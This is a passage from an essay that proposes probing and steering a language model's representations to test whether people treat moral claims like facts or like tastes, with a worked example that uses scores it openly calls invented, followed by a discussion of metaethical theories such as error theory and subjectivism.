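The surveys show how a carelessly chosen direction might represent confidence or consensus instead of objectivity, since most familiar facts are certain and widely accepted, and many familiar tastes are not widely shared. To avoid this, the researchers should include facts that people dispute and tastes that nearly everyone shares. The scores in this table are invented.

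| Disagreement | Nearly everyone takes one side | Opinion is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Whether Boston is north of Miami: 3.0 | Whether Mars once had life: 2.5 |
| Taste | Whether fresh bread smells better than sour milk: 1.0 | Whether coriander tastes good: 0.5 |
| Moral claim | Whether robbing a bank for a holiday is wrong: 2.6 | Whether abortion is permissible: 1.3 |

Each moral claim can then be placed between a taste and a fact with a similar level of agreement:

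position = (moral score − taste score) / (fact score − taste score)

On a scale from taste (0) to fact (1), robbery scores (2.6 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.8 and abortion scores (1.3 − 0.5) / (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.4. The two raw moral scores differ by 1.3. Consensus seems to account for 0.5 of that, because the scores for facts and for tastes each differ by 0.5. The remaining 0.8 would be a real difference in how the model treats the two claims. A proper study would use hundreds of exchanges of each kind, including disputed facts that nobody can check, like Caesar's wine.

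The researchers could then steer the model along this direction. If the direction represents whether both sides can be right, steering should change how the model predicts a bystander would respond to the quarrel, from "one of you must be wrong" to "you just see it differently", without changing how confident the model is in the claim or whether it condemns the robbery. They could also adapt Sarkissian and colleagues' design by placing one of the speakers in a distant culture. If the model then represented the disagreement about robbery more like one about taste, but did not do the same for the disagreement about Boston's location, it would have learned both the relativist and the objectivist parts of people's thinking.

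Base models would be better subjects here than assistants, because a developer who prefers tact could train an assistant to say that people just see abortion differently.

An average position of 0.4 is also ambiguous. Each writer might treat abortion as something between a fact and a taste, or 40 per cent of writers might treat it as a fact and 60 per cent as a taste. The researchers could check by adding earlier posts by the same writers to the prompt. If the scores then split into two groups, the variation is between people. If each writer is consistent within a topic but varies between topics, that would fit Gill's proposal. If the same writer treats the same claim both ways in a single argument, Loeb's proposal looks more plausible. And if trivial rewording changes the scores for moral claims but not those for facts and tastes, Bush may be right that there is no determinate conception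 for the model to learn.

### Conceptions of morality and theories of meaning

Even a perfect result would only show how people think of morality, and they may be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that many people expect a ball shot out of a curved tube to keep curving, when it actually travels in a straight line. A model trained on their predictions would learn the same mistake, but this would not be evidence against Newtonian physics. Likewise, a model might treat the wrongness of robbery exactly as it treats the location of Boston because people are right that robbery is objectively wrong, or because they share the mistaken belief that it is.

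A defender of the presumptive argument may answer that we should trust appearances until we have a reason not to. But anti-realists claim to have such reasons, and some of these can explain why morality would seem objective even if it weren't. The philosophers Michael Ruse and Richard Joyce have suggested that people who saw their obligations as objective were more likely to meet them, cooperated better and left more descendants. The argument has a more basic problem if Pölzler and Wright are right that morality doesn't seem objective to most people.

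The evidence could matter more to theories about what moral words mean, since a word's meaning depends at least partly on how people use it. Error theory is the most vulnerable, because it depends partly on the claim that moral judgments purport to state objective facts. If evidence from a model showed that people treat most moral disagreements like disagreements about whether coriander tastes good, that claim would be harder to defend, and error theorists would lose their reason for calling ordinary moral judgments false.

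About three quarters of the answers in Pölzler and Wright's study contradicted Ayer's claim that moral sentences cannot be true or false. Quasi-realists can accept those answers. Simple subjectivism holds that "Robbery is wrong" means "I disapprove of robbery". It therefore predicts that two people who argue about robbery are no more in conflict than two people who state their ages. A high position for robbery would count against that prediction.

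Other theories make no claim about what ordinary speakers have in mind. A Cornell realist, for instance, can say that people refer to wrongness even if they have false beliefs about it. English speakers once classed whales as fish, but they were still referring to mammals when they said "whale". A model trained only on their writing would probably class whales as fish too.
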